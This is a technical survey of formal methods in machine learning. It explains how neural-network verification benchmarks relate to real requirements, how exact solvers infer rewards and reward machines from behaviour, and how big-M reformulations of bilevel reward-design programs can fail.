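| Benchmark | Requirement | Set given to the verifier | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | correct advice for certain aircraft states | the same states | none |
| MetaRoom | same label when the camera moves slightly | a separate range for each pixel value | relaxation, if the ranges cover every camera position |
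| safeNLP | same class for every rewording of a sentence | a box around some rewordings, expressed as numbers | neither relaxation nor restriction |
| distribution shift | same label when a digit is slanted | images produced by a generative model | neither relaxation nor restriction |

ACAS Xu consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation and scores five possible advisories. A property gives ranges for the five numbers and a condition on the scores. Because the engineer states the requirement in the network's own input variables, both proofs and counterexamples apply to real inputs.

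The competition checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. These properties cover only part of the possible states, whereas some learned controllers must satisfy their properties in every state. Verifying the competition's properties also doesn't prove that two aircraft will never collide, because that depends on accurate sensors, on whether the pilots follow the advice, and on how the aircraft move afterwards.

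### A camera movement as pixel ranges

MetaRoom tests classifiers that recognise indoor objects from a robot's camera. It projects a dense three-dimensional map of the scene onto the image from nearby camera positions and records the lowest and highest value that occurs for each of the 5,376 pixel values. The verifier then lets each value vary within its range, independently of the others.

A real camera movement changes the pixels together. Suppose that, as the camera moves past an edge, one pixel's brightness rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while its neighbour's falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the two always add up to 1. The pixel ranges also allow both to be 0.8. If the ranges cover every camera position, they form a relaxation of the movement. A proof carries over to the movement, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces. If the designers computed the ranges from a sample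 of positions, the image from a position between two samples could fall outside them, and even a proof might not carry over.

Larger movements widen the ranges and admit more impossible images. The benchmark uses tiny movements, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees in either direction. Covering one centimetre in such steps would take 500 proofs, and covering every combination of one centimetre of movement and one degree of rotation would take a million.

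Sets that follow the movement more closely can cover a much larger range of movement. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) studies networks that classify three-dimensional points directly, without projecting them onto pixels. Its relaxations of the rotation were tight enough to certify almost all objects for turns of up to 60 degrees in either direction around one axis.

### Rewordings of a sentence as a box

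The networks in safeNLP recognise requests for medical advice and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) describe in *NLP Verification* how they built the properties. A language model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to place sentences with similar meanings close together. The benchmark uses 30 numbers per sentence. The team generates variants of a sentence by adding typing errors, changing words and asking a chatbot to rephrase it. They then draw the smallest box that contains all the variants' embeddings, and the verifier checks whether the network assigns every point in the box to the same class.

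Most points in such a box don't correspond to any sentence. The embedding can't be inverted, so an engineer who receives a counterexample usually can't tell whether it matches a sentence a user could type. This also applies to the counterexamples that tools found for most safeNLP properties in the 2026 competition. The box may also leave out rewordings that the team didn't generate. So neither a proof nor a counterexample settles whether the system meets the original requirement.

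Smaller boxes are easier to verify but less useful. Casadio and colleagues measured this on the medical questions, using the verifier ERAN and a network without robust training.

| Boxes | Boxes proved | Generated rewordings inside a box |
|---|---|---|
| cube around each sentence, 0.005 in each direction | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| cube around each sentence, 0.05 in each direction | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| box around rewordings of each sentence | 50.09% | 28.74% |
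| one box for the whole class | 0% | 37.13% |

Casadio and colleagues call the results for the smallest cubes "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". With robust training, more varied rewordings and a complete verifier, the proved boxes contained up to 70.6% of the generated medical rewordings and 21.65% of those about robots. Rewordings outside the boxes had no guarantee. Coverage of real users' questions may be lower, because the same methods generated the rewordings used to build the boxes and those used to test them.

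A box can also contain a sentence with a different meaning. In the worst case, this happened in 3 of 3,400 boxes for the robot questions and in none for the medical ones. One of these sentences was "You a chump", a rewording of an insult. The network provably puts every point in the box in the same class, so the proof guarantees that it mistakes this insult for a question about being a machine.

Three in 3,400 is a low rate, but the test could only find misplaced sentences among the 40,270 that the team generated. The rewordings used to build the boxes weren't fully reliable either. Two annotators checked 50 chatbot rewordings from the robot dataset. One judged that 20% no longer had the right label, and the other judged that 24% didn't.

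### Images defined by a generative model

The distribution-shift benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises handwritten digits when they are slanted. Wu and colleagues train a generative model that takes an image and a short list of numbers, called a code, and produces a changed image. They join this generator to the classifier and verify the two as one network. The property covers every code within a distance δ of a central one. The method can also describe changes such as fog, for which nobody has a simple formula.

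The generator may fail to produce some slanted digits, and it may produce images that aren't slanted digits. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a theoretical result about how closely such a generator matches real images. If training went well, then with high probability each real changed image has a code within α of the central one, and the generator turns that code into an image within β of the real one. The real image may therefore lie close to the verified set without being in it. If δ is at least α, verifying every image within β of a generated one would cover these real images, but it might still miss the rare ones that don't meet the α and β bounds.

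Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but point out that an engineer can inspect a counterexample to see what went wrong. If the picture is a recognisable digit, the classifier failed; otherwise, the generator failed and may need more training data. But a successful proof produces no counterexample, so an engineer can't learn from it that the generator leaves out some slanted digits.

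The verified range was also small in their tests. Of 100 correctly classified digits, they could certify 76 against slanting at δ = 0.1, 4 at δ = 0.2 and none at δ = 0.5. For changes in brightness, they could certify 99, 96 and 89 at the same distances. The distance δ isn't measured in degrees of slant, and the same δ can allow different amounts of change for different images and generators. Someone has to look at generated samples to find out what a proof at δ = 0.1 covers.

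### What certified accuracy measures

Robustness within a small radius of each image is a suitable property to verify when the concern is faint noise or an attacker who can add only faint noise. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen produced six image classifiers using certified training, which optimises a network for provable robustness as well as accuracy. Kaulen then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

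In Ladner and colleagues' results, standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy counts only those that the verifier also proves robust. The last column adds the time-outs to the certified accuracy, which gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Highest possible robust accuracy |
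|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

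The first network classified 8,354 images correctly, and the verifier proved 6,604 of them robust. The verifier timed out on 658 images, so the true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy at the same radius, but it may be more robust, because its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out after 1,000 seconds each, and these timeouts took almost 35 days of computing time.

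The proofs behind a certified accuracy of 66.04% cover only the images close to the 6,604 test images, so they don't guarantee anything about a particular new photograph. For new photographs of the same kind, the figure is a statistical estimate with a sampling error of about one percentage point in either direction. It could be very different for photographs taken with another camera or in fog.

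An operator could also run the verifier on each new image. A proof would show that no change within the radius alters the label, though not that the label is right. If an attacker has already changed the image by at most 2/255, the original lies within 2/255 of the image received, so the proof also shows that the attack didn't change the label. However, the check could take more than 1,000 seconds, and many images would fail it.

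### The case for narrow properties

The main argument for proving narrow properties is that a proof covers cases that tests can't. No test could try all 5^3072 images around a photograph, but a few thousand photographs taken in fog give useful evidence about how the system performs in fog. An engineer can therefore prove robustness to small changes, test larger ones, and monitor the system in use for inputs unlike those covered by the proof or the tests.

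The aerospace company Collins takes a similar approach in its competition benchmark, which contains networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Some properties limit how much the estimate may change when sensor readings change, and others require the estimate to stay within an expected range for given readings. Collins treats such checks as one step towards showing certification authorities that a network has no unintended functions.

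In safeNLP, the verified network is meant to filter input to a chatbot. If a box contains an unrelated sentence, the chatbot discloses that it is a machine when nobody asked, which does little harm. Rewordings outside the boxes are the greater risk, and the developer has to rely on tests for those. An operator could also count how many real questions fall inside a proved box to see how much of the chatbot's actual use the proofs cover.

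The objection is that people will read more into a proof than it supports. Someone who hears that a network is "verified robust" may not ask about the radius, or may mistake 66% for the chance that a decision is safe. Casadio and colleagues warn against telling users that every sentence in a verified box belongs to its class. That error is more serious if the filter is meant to let safe sentences through, because a dangerous sentence inside a "safe" box would then count as verifiably safe.

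The seriousness of this objection depends on what developers publish. Casadio and colleagues want them to report the share of boxes proved, the share of rewordings the boxes contain, and the share of boxes that contain unrelated sentences. If developers reported only the first figure, the smallest cubes would look best, even though they contain almost none of the rewordings.

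## Inferring a reward function with exact optimisation

The verifiers in the earlier sections check a property that an engineer wrote down. For many tasks, nobody can write the goal down precisely. An experienced driver, for example, balances speed, comfort and safety without being able to say how much weight each gets. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal, as a reward function, from the driver's behaviour. Some methods use an exact solver to find the reward that fits best or the smallest one that fits. But many rewards usually explain the same behaviour, and a proof of optimality doesn't show which of them the driver has.

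The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each step. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

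Suppose a warehouse robot is either in the aisle or at the dock and has two buttons. The right button takes it to the dock or keeps it there, and the left button does the same for the aisle. An observer sees that the operator always presses the right button and wants to know why. The discount factor is 0.9.

### The inequalities behind an observed policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward R depends only on the state. The value V of a state is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. If the matrix P contains the transition probabilities under the observed policy, then

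V = R + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹R.

The policy is optimal if no other action leads to next states with a higher expected value. The reward of the current state drops out of this comparison because it is the same for every action, as Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If Pₐ contains the transition probabilities of action a, the condition is

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

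The observer knows the transition probabilities and γ, so these inequalities are linear in R. For the robot, they require the dock's value to be at least the aisle's. The two values differ by R(dock) − R(aisle), so the condition reduces to R(dock) ≥ R(aisle).

Any reward that is the same in every state, such as the all-zero reward, satisfies these inequalities for any policy, because both sides are then equal. Every action is optimal under such a reward, so it is consistent with any behaviour and cannot be used to choose between actions.

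### Choosing one reward

Ng and Russell therefore add an objective. For each state, their linear program takes the gap in next-state value between the observed action and the best alternative. It maximises the sum of these gaps minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. The rewards also need upper and lower limits, because doubling them doubles the gaps. With a penalty weight of c, the robot problem is to

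maximise 2·(R(dock) − R(aisle)) − c·(|R(dock)| + |R(aisle)|), subject to R(dock) ≥ R(aisle).

Another option is to choose the feasible reward closest to a prior guess. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021), a review of methods for inferring objectives from decisions, describes this as the most common choice when the data fit exactly. If the original problem is a linear program, so is the inverse problem, provided distance is measured by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest absolute change. The last row of the table uses the largest change.

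| Criterion | R(aisle) | R(dock) |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1, rewards from −1 to 1 | −1 | 1 |
| c = 1, rewards from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c = 3, rewards from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| closest to a guess of 0.6 for the aisle and 0.2 for the dock | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The behaviour is the same in all four rows, and each answer is a global optimum. The −1 in the first row comes from the lower limit, so it doesn't mean that the operator dislikes the aisle. In the third row, the penalty is heavy enough to bring back the all-zero reward. In the last row, the guess contradicts the behaviour, so the closest feasible reward lies on the edge of the feasible set, where both buttons are equally good.

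If no useful reward makes the data exactly optimal, the modeller can penalise the mismatch instead. Chan and colleagues note that ways of writing the optimality condition that are equivalent for exact data lead to different penalties. The choice of penalty can change the inferred reward. Modellers can also use the same mathematics to design prices or incentives that steer an agent.

### Same behaviour, different recommendations

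Rewards can also depend on the action. Consider two explanations of the operator's behaviour:

- The place reward pays 1 for every step that starts at the dock.
- The button reward pays 0.9 for every press of the right button.

Under the place reward, pressing right instead of left means starting the next step at the dock, which is worth 1, or 0.9 after discounting. Under the button reward, pressing right is worth 0.9 immediately. Both rewards make the right button better by the same amount in both states, so they explain the behaviour equally well. Occasional mistakes wouldn't distinguish the two rewards either if the frequency of mistakes depends only on this difference.

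Now a technician swaps the wiring, so the right button leads to the aisle and the left button to the dock.

| Advantage of pressing right | Place reward | Button reward |
|---|---|---|
| original wiring | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| swapped wiring | −0.9 | 0.9 |

Maximising the place reward now means pressing the left button, but maximising the button reward still means pressing the right one, which would keep the robot in the aisle forever.

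Assuming that rewards depend only on the state excludes the button reward and resolves the ambiguity in this small problem. But if the operator does care about the button, perhaps because the left one is faulty, the assumption also excludes the true reward, and nothing in the solver's output shows this.

### When behaviour identifies the reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove how much ambiguity remains when the observer knows the policy perfectly. Their agent receives a bonus for acting randomly, with weight λ, so it takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, the observer can choose any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward fits both the policy and those values:

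f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·(expected v of the next state).

With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n·k numbers. The policy fixes n·(k − 1) of them, which leaves one free number per state. The robot has two states, so two numbers remain free. One is a constant added to every reward, which never changes behaviour. The other is the difference v(dock) − v(aisle). Setting this difference to 0 gives the button reward, and setting it to 1 gives the place reward, apart from a constant.

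According to Cao and colleagues, the popular maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume a demonstrator who considers only the immediate reward. This amounts to giving every state the same value. If such a method fits a separate reward to each state and action of the robot, it therefore infers the button reward.

More observations of the same robot with the same wiring can't resolve the ambiguity. A second theorem shows that if two agents are assumed to share a reward but face sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors, their policies together either determine the reward up to a constant or show that no single reward fits both. Watching the operator after the wiring change would be enough. So would watching an operator with a discount factor of 0.5, for whom the advantage of pressing right is 0.5 under the place reward but still 0.9 under the button reward.

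In practice, the observer has to estimate the policies from data. If the two environments are too similar, small errors in these estimates can become large errors in the reward.

### Keeping every feasible reward

An engineer can also keep the whole set of rewards that fit. Linear inequalities define this set, so a solver can check whether a claim holds for every reward in it. To compare two plans, the solver minimises the first plan's return minus the second's over the set. If the minimum is positive, the first plan is better under every feasible reward, including the true one if the set contains it. For the robot with swapped wiring, the minimum is negative whichever plan comes first, so the better plan depends on which feasible reward is used. Keeping only one reward would hide this ambiguity.

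Most earlier work on such sets assumes an optimal demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace this assumption with a declared limit ε on how far each demonstrator's return may fall short of the best possible. A reward r belongs to the feasible set if there are numbers v(s) that meet two conditions:

- For every state and action, v(s) is at least r(s, a) plus γ times the expected v of the next state.
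- Each demonstrator's return under r is within its own ε of the average v over the starting states, with both put on the same scale.

The first condition makes v an upper limit on the return of any policy. Given that limit, the second implies that the demonstrator's return is within ε of the best policy's. Both conditions are linear in r and v, and each new demonstrator adds one inequality, which never enlarges the set.

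Kim and colleagues prove two results about what the set contains. First, the optimal policy is nearly optimal under every reward in the set if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like that policy and the demonstrators' limits are small. The second result doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator, but it requires every seriously wrong reward to violate at least one demonstrator's limit, so the demonstrators must together cover the task and their limits must be tight.

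They tested the method in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy's return falls below the best possible return, with both measured under the inferred reward.

| Demonstrators | Method | Shortfall with 1 | Shortfall with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| each knows a different portal | feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| each knows a different portal | maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
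| each knows one more portal than the last | feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| each knows one more portal than the last | maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

By this measure alone, a constant reward would get a perfect score of zero. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver may return a constant reward because of how it breaks ties, so they choose the reward in the set that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. The modeller also chooses that objective.

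They also trained a reward model based on a small language model, using five demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. It scored the optimal response higher than a nearly optimal one in 75.2% of cases, compared with 50% for a constant reward. They used gradient training with penalties instead of the linear program, so a trained reward may violate the constraints that the theorems rely on.

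The guarantees depend on the declared limits. If ε is too large, the set contains more rewards than necessary, but a conclusion that holds for all of them is still valid. If ε is too small, the set may exclude the true reward, and the solver reports a problem only if no reward is left. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild values and tightening them gradually, but this doesn't guarantee that the true reward stays in the set.

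### Reward machines

Some goals depend on what happened earlier. A robot sent to bring coffee to an office should get a reward on arrival only if it picked up the coffee first. A reward machine tracks this history with a small number of nodes. At each step, it reads a label such as "coffee" or "office", moves to another node and outputs a reward.

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) describes how a SAT solver can find the smallest machine that fits a set of traces, each consisting of labels and the rewards received. In a typical encoding, a true-or-false variable represents each possible transition, such as "coffee leads from node 1 to node 2". The constraints give each node exactly one transition per label and require the machine's rewards to match every trace. The solver tries one node, then two, and so on until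 the constraints are satisfiable. The failures at smaller sizes prove that no smaller machine fits.

Suppose the robot must bring coffee to the office without hitting an obstacle, and the observer has two traces. The trace "coffee, office" ends with a reward of 1, and "obstacle, office" ends with a reward of 0. A machine with one node can't fit both traces, because it would have to give a reward of both 1 and 0 for "office". At least two different machines with two nodes can.

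| Labels | True reward at the end | Machine that remembers only coffee | Machine that remembers only obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, office | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| obstacle, office | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| office | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| coffee, obstacle, office | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The true task needs three nodes, one each for the start, carrying coffee and failure. The solver correctly proves that two are enough to fit the data, and either machine is a valid answer. An agent that maximised the first machine's reward would carry coffee through an obstacle if that route were shorter. Two more unrewarded traces, "office" and "obstacle, coffee, office", would rule out every two-node machine.

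Xu and colleagues use the choice of the smallest machine to prove that their method eventually finds one that agrees with the true machine on every label sequence the environment allows. The agent learns with the current machine, and whenever a reward contradicts it, the solver fits a new machine to all the contradictions found so far.

The proof requires episodes of at least 2^(m+1)·(n+1) − 1 steps for m environment states and n machine nodes. With 16 states and four nodes, that is 655,359 steps. The experiments used episodes of 100 to 1,000 steps and replaced the SAT solver with a faster heuristic that lacks the guarantee. The agent still learned optimal policies. In a driving task with right-of-way rules, the learned machine differed from the true one but gave the same rewards for every sequence that could occur on that map, though the rewards might differ on another map.

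### How long the traces must be

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows how to infer the reward machine without observing any rewards. If the agent acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes of the machine. Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint for the SAT solver.

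They prove that histories of length |S|·u² are enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. In the proof, the true machine and the learned one run side by side, and together with the environment they have at most |S|·u² combined states. Any longer history therefore visits some combination twice, and removing the loop between the two visits gives a shorter history with the same result.

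For a patrol task on a 4 × 4 grid, described by a machine with four nodes, the limit is 256 steps, but six were enough in practice. Shehab and colleagues showed this by using the solver to find every solution instead of just one. It returned six machines, each of them the true machine with its nodes renamed.

The theorem guarantees only that the inferred machine leads to the same behaviour as the true one. In another test, a robot had to stack blocks in arrangement a and then in arrangement b, without passing through arrangement d. Success gave a reward of 1 at every later step, while passing through d gave 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affected its reward, so it acted at random. It therefore behaved the same after "a, other, b" as after "a, other, d, b", although the first was much more desirable. More than 1,000 machines with four nodes,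 the number in the true machine, fitted the robot's behaviour, and so did a machine with three nodes. Longer histories wouldn't help tell the two outcomes apart, because the robot behaves the same way after both.

Shehab and colleagues first assumed that the observer knows each state's label. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) let the solver infer the labels too, and prove that the same length is sufficient. On the patrol task, nine-step histories left 36 solutions, all identical to the true one except for their names. On a pick-up and delivery task, three-step histories left more than 150,000 candidates, while nine-step histories left 12, which again differed only in their names.

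Nine steps on the patrol task produced 414 million pairs of histories and took up about 25 gigabytes, so Shehab and colleagues also tested a method that selects pairs on which about half of the remaining candidates disagree. It needed 292,000 pairs and half the computing time, and 96.6% of trials reached the correct solutions by a depth of 13 steps. These tests used grids of 16 cells and assumed access to the agent's exact policy, which an observer would normally have to estimate.

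### What the solver settles and what it assumes

| Answer | What the solver proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| best reward from a linear program | no reward in this class scores higher for these data | features, scoring rule, transition probabilities, optimal demonstrator |
| set of feasible rewards | every reward in this class outside the set violates a demonstrator's limit | features, transition probabilities, declared limits |
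| smallest reward machine | no machine with fewer nodes fits these traces | labels |

When a task has too many states to give each its own reward, the reward is instead a weighted sum of measurable features, and the solver infers only the weights. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, keep every set of weights that agrees with a person's stated preferences between pairs of outcomes. For a driving task, they list trip duration, cost, peak acceleration and passenger satisfaction as possible features. They assume the features capture the real objectives. If the designer leaves out passenger satisfaction, no choice of weights can express a preference for it, however many preferences the person states.

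Wrong labels can leave the solver without an answer. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a robot's sensors place coffee, offices and obstacles in the wrong cells. Histories with different rewards can then have identical labels, so no machine fits them. Because the solver may keep adding nodes, Verginis and colleagues recommend limiting the machine's size. They also update the labels as new sensor readings arrive. If the wrong labels cause no such conflict in the observed traces, the solver returns a machine that fits those traces perfectly.

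The assumption that the demonstrator is rational is harder to check, because almost any behaviour is optimal for some reward. If the warehouse operator presses the right button out of habit, the linear program still returns a reward that makes the habit optimal.

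## Designing rewards when the agent's response is part of the program

Reward design is the reverse of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. A designer sets rewards, usually within a budget, so that an agent who maximises them will behave as the designer wants. For example, a network defender can plant decoy machines that look valuable so that an attacker goes after them instead of the real targets.

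To choose a good reward, the designer has to predict the agent's response to every possible reward, and each response is the solution of an optimisation problem. The designer's problem therefore has the agent's problem among its constraints, which makes it a bilevel program. Standard MILP solvers don't accept nested problems, so modellers convert them to a single level. The conversion is exact in principle, but it relies on constants that modellers often guess and on an assumption about how the agent chooses between equally good actions.

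### From two problems to one

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example small enough to convert by hand. An agent moves through a 4 × 4 grid to one of two goals, worth 3 and 2. The route to the goal worth 2 passes through a cell where the designer can place an extra reward x of at most 1. The designer gets 1 if the agent visits this cell and 0 otherwise.

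Let p be the probability that the agent takes the route through the designer's cell, and q the probability that it goes straight to the better goal. The designer's problem is to

maximise p, subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, where p and q maximise (2 + x)·p + 3q subject to p + q = 1 and p, q ≥ 0.

The first step replaces the agent's problem with its optimality conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These introduce a new variable v, called a multiplier, which here equals the value of the best route:

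v ≥ 2 + x, v ≥ 3, p·(v − 2 − x) = 0, q·(v − 3) = 0.

The two products mean that the agent takes a route only if no other route gives a higher reward. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) proves that when the agent's problem is linear, the conditions hold exactly when the agent's choice is optimal and the multipliers solve the dual problem, a companion linear program with the same optimal value. Replacing the agent's problem with these conditions therefore doesn't change which choices are optimal for the agent.

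The products aren't linear, so a MILP can't include them directly. Each one requires at least one of two non-negative quantities to be zero. The second step, which Fortuny-Amat and McCarl published in 1981, expresses this with a binary variable z and big-M constants:

p ≤ z, v − 2 − x ≤ M·(1 − z).

If z = 1, the agent may take the first route, but that route must be the best one. If z = 0, the agent doesn't take the first route, and that route may fall short of the best one by up to M. In this example the shortfall is never more than 1, so M = 1 is large enough. The second product has its own binary variable.

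In a general Markov decision process, each state-action pair has a condition like this. The probability p becomes the expected discounted number of times the agent takes that action in that state, and each state has its own v. A 6 × 6 grid with four actions has up to 144 such conditions.

As in the encoding of a ReLU, the result is exact only if the constants are valid bounds. The agent's own variables often have natural limits, such as 1 for a probability, but multipliers usually don't.

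### An optimum of 1 that should be 102

Pineda and Morales (2018), in *Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms*, show how badly a guessed constant can fail. In their example, the designer picks x between 0 and 2 to maximise x + y. The agent then picks the smallest y that satisfies

y ≥ 0 and x − 0.01y ≤ 1.

If x is at most 1, the agent chooses y = 0. When x is above 1, it must choose y = 100·(x − 1). The designer's best choice is therefore x = 2, which makes the agent choose y = 100, for a total of 102.

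The optimality conditions add a multiplier for each of the agent's two constraints:

λ₁ + 0.01λ₂ = 1, λ₁·y = 0, λ₂·(1 − x + 0.01y) = 0, λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0.

At the true optimum, y is positive, so λ₁ must be 0 and λ₂ must be 100. A multiplier measures how much the agent's cost rises when its constraint tightens by one unit. Lowering the limit of 1 by 0.01 forces y up by 1, which is why λ₂ is so large.

Now suppose the modeller limits both multipliers to 50 and the other two quantities to 200. The two binary variables give four cases to check.

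| Multipliers allowed to be positive | Best total, multipliers up to 50 | Best total, multipliers up to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| only λ₂ | infeasible | 102 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| only λ₁ | 1 | 1 |
| neither | infeasible | infeasible |

The limit of 50 rules out λ₂ = 100, and therefore every choice of x above 1. The solver returns x = 1, y = 0 and a total of 1 as the proved optimum.

Modellers commonly check their constants by trial and error. If a multiplier or other bounded quantity has reached its limit after solving, they raise that limit and solve again. Otherwise, they accept the answer. Here the solver CPLEX returned λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0, both far below 50, so the answer passed the check. The values λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 50 fit the same answer and would have triggered another solve, but Pineda and Morales tried more than 20 settings and CPLEX returned the first pair every time.

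How large the limit on a multiplier must be also depends on the constraint's units. Multiplying the agent's second constraint by 100 gives 100x − y ≤ 100, which describes the same problem. Its multiplier at the optimum is then only 1, so a limit of 50 would have been more than enough.

A constant that is too small restricts the problem, so the solver may miss better choices for the designer, even though the response it reports is one the agent would really give. How much this matters depends on who the designer is. If the outer player is an attacker trying to damage a power grid and the inner player is the operator limiting the damage, an engineer would read a result of 1 as proof that the damage can't exceed 1, when the solver may have missed a more damaging attack.

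### Checking a constant and computing one

A constant is correct if it preserves the designer's optimal solutions. It doesn't have to admit every possible multiplier, because a linear program that has an optimum always attains it at a corner of its feasible set. Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues (2019), in *There’s No Free Lunch*, study two conditions that each guarantee correctness:

- The constant excludes no corner of the set of feasible multipliers. Deciding whether a given constant meets this condition is coNP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every problem.
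- The constant excludes none of the agent's optimal multipliers, whatever the designer chooses. Checking this is as hard as solving the bilevel program itself.

Neither condition is necessary, since a constant may exclude some corners and still preserve the designer's optimum. Kleinert and colleagues expect that checking whether a constant preserves the optimum is at least as hard, but they don't prove it.

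They also conclude that no efficient general method can verify or compute a correct constant unless P = NP. Buchheim (2023), in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*, points out that the claim about computing doesn't follow, and proves that a correct constant can always be computed in polynomial time.

The two results are compatible because a generous limit can be easy to find even when it is hard to tell whether a smaller one would be valid. Route lengths are an example. On a map with 50 junctions, a route that visits no junction twice has at most 49 segments, so 49 is a valid limit for any such map. A limit of 48 is also valid unless some route visits every junction exactly once, and determining whether such a route exists is a famously hard problem. *On Big-M Reformulations of Bilevel Linear Programs* (Ketkov and Prokopyev, 2026)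 uses this construction in one of its hardness proofs.

Buchheim's limit comes from a formula for the corners of a linear program. Once the data are scaled to whole numbers, each multiplier at a corner is a ratio of two determinants, and the denominator is at least 1 in absolute value. Suppose the agent has r constraints, not counting sign conditions, with coefficients of at most W in absolute value, and its objective has coefficients of at most Q. The constant for the multiplier side is then

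M = Q·(1 + r·r!·Wʳ).

In Pineda and Morales's example, r = 1, W = 100 and Q = 1, which gives 101. The smallest value that works is 100.

Ketkov and Prokopyev ask whether a modeller could instead guess a constant, solve the program, and then check the answer. They prove that checking whether the reported optimum is correct is also coNP-complete. In their proof, setting the constants to 1 leaves the solver with a single feasible choice, all zeros. Whether that choice is optimal depends on an arbitrary 0–1 program that the solver never explores. An approximate check is also hard, because for any fixed fraction below 1, it is coNP-hard to decide whether the loss stays within that fraction of the range between the best and worst possible values.

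All these hardness results concern the worst case, so a modeller who knows the structure of a particular problem may be able to derive a good constant directly.

### When the valid constant is huge

"Polynomial size" refers to the number of digits in Buchheim's constant, whose value can grow exponentially. With ten constraints, W = 10 and Q = 1, the formula gives about 3.6 × 10¹⁷. A solver can't use a constant that large reliably, because at Gurobi's default integrality tolerance of 0.00001, a quantity that the binary variable should force to zero could reach 3.6 × 10¹². Even at the tightest tolerance, it could reach 3.6 × 10⁸.

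Some problems require huge constants. Buchheim gives a chain of variables in which the first equals 1 and each later one is double the last. No coefficient exceeds 2, but the 60th variable equals 2⁵⁹, or about 5.8 × 10¹⁷.

A smaller constant can also cause trouble. In the 1-versus-102 example, suppose the modeller raises the limit on the multipliers to 100,000 and keeps the other limits at 200. The solver may then set the first binary variable to 0.00001 and treat it as 0. This allows both λ₁ = 1 and y = 199.998, although one of them should be zero.

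| Limit on multipliers | Reported x | Reported y | Reported total | Agent's real y at that x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 2 | 100 | 102 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2 | up to 199.998 | up to 201.998 | 100 |

The small constant hides a good choice from the designer, while the large one promises a response that the agent won't give.

Markov decision processes often have much better constants. *Markov Decision Process Design* (Brown, Sinha and Schaefer, 2023) studies a designer who, for example, buys a fleet of vehicles and then operates it at the lowest cost. With a discount factor γ, the expected discounted number of times the agent takes any action is at most 1/(1 − γ). If no step costs more than t, the shortfall of any action is at most t/(1 − γ). With t = 5, these limits are 10 and 50 for γ = 0.9, and 1,000 and 5,000 for γ = 0.999, which a solver can still handle. Without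 discounting, as in the grid example, the formulas give no limit, so the modeller needs another argument, such as a maximum number of steps.

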